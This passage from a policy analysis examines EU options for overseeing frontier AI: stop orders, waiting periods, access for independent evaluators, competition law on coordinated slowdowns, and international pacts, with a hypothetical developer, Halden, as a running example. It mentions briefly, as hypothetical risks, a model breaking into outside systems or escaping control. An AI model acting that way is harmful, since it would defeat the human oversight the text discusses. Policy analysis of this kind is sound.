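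- independent evaluators receive access close to that of employees;
- a much more capable model has to wait about 60 to 90 days before the company can use it to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait;
- the authorities can stop training or deployment when a model reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security measures.

The second and fifth principles differ in how much discretion they give officials. "Unacceptable risk" can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also lets an official stop a model for poor reasons. In June, Amodei had proposed limiting the blocking power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that speeds up the other dangers. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). A fixed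 capability level is more predictable, but officials must be able to measure it, and Halden's trial with 60 novices showed how uncertain such measurements can be.

The waiting period partly avoids this problem because it applies without proof that the model is dangerous. Halden finishes training on 30 April. It could use the model for safety research immediately, but could not use it to develop a successor until 29 June under a 60-day rule, or 29 July under a 90-day rule. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, which for Halden would end on 14 May. Someone must still decide which models count as much more capable, and engineers can argue about whether a task is safety research.

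Two other triggers would be easier to prove because they depend on events that leave records. Officials could stop work after a model breaks into an outside system, until the company has found and fixed the cause. They could also stop work when a company refuses access to evaluators. Innocent companies could avoid this second trigger by granting access. But stopping work after a break-in comes too late to prevent the first one.

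Developers save copies during training and can resume from the latest, which limits the cost of stopping a run. Halden's 2027 run uses about 11,000 accelerators. At €2 per chip-hour, a 30-day stop costs about €16 million, or less if Halden can use the chips for other work. The delay could cost far more if a competitor releases a similar model first. A law could compensate companies for mistaken orders, but officials with a small budget might then hesitate to issue justified ones.

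### Who decides

Under the EU treaties, FAST itself could probably not hold an open-ended power to stop development. Since a 1958 judgment known as Meroni, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can delegate to other bodies. In 2014, however, it upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling (bets that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The legislation set precise conditions, and courts could review the regulator's decisions. The Court also accepted Article 114, the internal-market provision on which the AI Act rests, as the legal basis for that power.

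That judgment helps supporters of a stop power, but training a model inside a laboratory is further from the market than trading shares. It would be simplest for the Commission to take the formal decision on FAST's advice. In an emergency, the Commission could impose a stop for 14 days and would then have to justify any extension. The Digital Services Act already lets the Commission order interim measures against the largest platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

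Critics of Amodei's essay think he overlooked the danger from officials. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that he wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the people who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The objection does not quite fit the June proposal, which included limits on political misuse, but it is still serious because a government could use a safety power to punish a company it dislikes. Narrow triggers, short time limits, published reasons and quick access to a judge would reduce that risk. In the EU, a company can ask the General Court to suspend a Commission decision while the main case continues.

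### A laboratory in California

An EU stop order would have full effect on a laboratory in Paris, where officials can visit the premises and national courts can enforce fines. EU officials cannot enter a laboratory in San Francisco without American consent. As with incident reports, the EU could instead make cooperation during development a condition of later selling in the EU. There is a precedent in medicines, where EU inspectors visit drug factories in Asia and a factory that refuses an inspection can lose access to the European market.

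Halden would then have to accept embedded evaluators in January 2027 or give up its plans to release the model in Europe in September. If it ignored a stop order in June, the Commission could refuse to let the model onto the market. Like any duty tied to release, the condition does not cover models kept inside the company. It also works poorly in an emergency, because losing European sales in September would not stop a dangerous experiment in June.

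The US government could also prevent European evaluators from working in American laboratories. Its June 2026 order on Anthropic's two newest models came late on a Friday afternoon and covered all foreign nationals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Hungarian or Finnish members of FAST would have lost their access that weekend. The EU could reduce this risk by accepting reports from American evaluators it had approved, provided they could send the findings to Brussels.

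The episode also shows that the US government, rather than the EU, can stop a Californian laboratory quickly. Amodei addressed his proposals to the US Congress, and a law along those lines would do more to control American laboratories than any EU amendment. He wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further. Under his proposals, companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules. But President Trump has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress, so such a law may take years.

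### Slowing down together

Laboratories could also agree to slow down without waiting for governments. Amodei's September plan includes common safety standards among companies in democratic countries and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

In Europe the main legal obstacle is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to train models more slowly fits that description closely. Signing it in California would not avoid the prohibition, because Article 101 also covers agreements made abroad if companies carry them out in the EU or if they have substantial effects there.

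In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement, made with Daimler, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The maximum fine for breaching Article 101 is 10% of worldwide turnover. Halden could therefore in theory be fined up to €200 million for agreeing with a rival to wait 60 days, compared with €60 million for neglecting its safety duties under the AI Act.

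However, a safety pause would be meant to protect the public, unlike the diesel agreement, which held back a technology that did so. Article 101 exempts restrictive agreements that bring improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition in place. Around 2000 the Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing-machine manufacturers to stop making their least efficient models. Buyers' savings on electricity and the benefit to the environment outweighed the loss of choice.

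Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. On that view, careful talks about common standards may be lawful if they do not hinder new competitors. Halden and its rivals could probably share warnings about incidents and agree on how to test whether models can help with biological weapons. Agreeing on how long to wait before using a new model would be riskier. Exchanging launch dates or training budgets would be hardest to defend, because companies can use that information to avoid competing.

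A law making the 60-day wait compulsory would remove most of the competition-law risk of a voluntary one, because companies do not break Article 101 when legislation leaves them no choice. For agreements that go beyond what the law requires, the Commission could publish guidance on what it will accept.

Even a lawful agreement would have limits. Eunews noted that Amodei wants to slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. Elon Musk, who endorsed the September essay, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That would reduce misuse but not the risks of internal deployment. Individual companies can also act without an agreement. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller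 research projects continued. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that made many such delays would fall behind unless its rivals also slowed down.

### Incumbents and latecomers

Le Pogam's other complaint, also made in the debate on licences, was that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. European developers have particular reason to worry, because Mistral in France and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, compete with much larger American firms. In the earlier example, a six-person evaluation team costs €1.5 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of Halden's turnover but 3% of turnover for a company that earns €50 million.

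Thresholds answer much of this objection. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes those that Anthropic proposed in June. The rules would apply only to developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would avoid the costs, even if they had a dangerous model. Anthropic accepted that the computation threshold would become outdated and suggested reviewing the criteria every year and eventually basing them on capability.

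Thresholds do not fully solve the problem of unequal enforcement. If Mistral grows large enough to fall under the rules, the EU could halt its training the same day, but it could only threaten an American rival with future exclusion from the market. In practice, a European company would face stricter rules than the companies it was trying to catch. Making evaluation during development a condition of sale for every company would narrow the gap, but only to the extent that American companies value European sales. Legislators could narrow it further by starting with evaluators and incident triggers, which impose few delays on a careful company, and postponing general capability limits until the United States has similar rules.

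Some governments think Europe should not be discussing a slowdown. At the meeting of digital ministers in Brussels on 1 December, Germany's Karsten Wildberger said that the calls from OpenAI and Anthropic deserved serious attention, but that the decision was not Europe's to make while it was still catching up. Poland's deputy minister Dariusz Standerski said that "legislation is not the solution" and called for more spending on cybersecurity and automatic responses to attacks.

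Their argument has some merit, because a pause by European laboratories alone would barely change global risk. It is weaker as an objection to compulsory evaluation, which does not require anyone to pause. Finland and Estonia want both more investment and better safety measures, which are compatible. European investment in cybersecurity would also help to contain an escaped model, but would not prevent the escape.

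Other critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises parts of his strategy but calls the standard of safety that Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would offer more protection than evaluators if every country obeyed it, but it would need the international agreement that countries have so far failed to reach.

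### The search for a global pact

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded to Amodei's September essay by promising to work with partners such as Canada and Britain on model evaluation, verification and early warning. She also planned to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. At the same time, she wanted Europe to "massively boost" its computing capacity to stay in the race.

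On 21 September she joined the leaders of more than 20 countries in signing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it. The signatories wanted compulsory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when models reach defined levels of capability.

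Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and defines no such levels. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. More than 30 countries had signed by early November, according to ERR News' *Estonian PM*. The call can achieve less without the countries that have the leading laboratories, but Germany and Spain have signed, and their support would matter for an EU amendment.

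Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the organisations behind November's open letter on enforcement asked EU leaders to support. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board coordinates standards among financial authorities but cannot force countries to adopt them. A similar board for AI could compare test results and spread warnings within months, but it could not stop a laboratory unless its members had that power in their own countries.

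EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. The Brussels Times reported that they heard from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. European Council President António Costa had written in his invitation that the main subject would be Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology. The leaders did not adopt a response plan or a power to stop AI development, but they agreed to discuss AI again.

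By late November, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU therefore renewed its push for a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but warned that it would take time, and Virkkunen was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The new Congress makes American safety legislation more likely, but Trump can veto bills, and a treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate.

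Amodei had published a new essay by the time the ministers met on 1 December. Tanács said that when even the head of a leading laboratory publishes such an essay, governments have to act, and he called on the EU to speak with one voice for an international agreement. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to play an important part in creating the rules, although some parts of the world regard AI safety as their own business. Pakosta asked for a global understanding of new dangers such as autonomous weapons.

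Support for international cooperation was broader than support for new EU law. Calling for a global pact commits a minister to less than backing an EU law, because other countries may refuse and nobody has to settle the details now. Germany and Poland together have about 27% of the EU's population, so they could not block an amendment alone, but they could with Italy and any fourth country. None of these governments has yet had to vote on a stop power.

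The leaders will discuss AI again at Alden Biesen castle in Belgium on 5 February 2027. The European Council sets the EU's political direction but does not pass laws, so leaders who want compulsory evaluators or a power to stop development would have to ask the Commission to propose an amendment.
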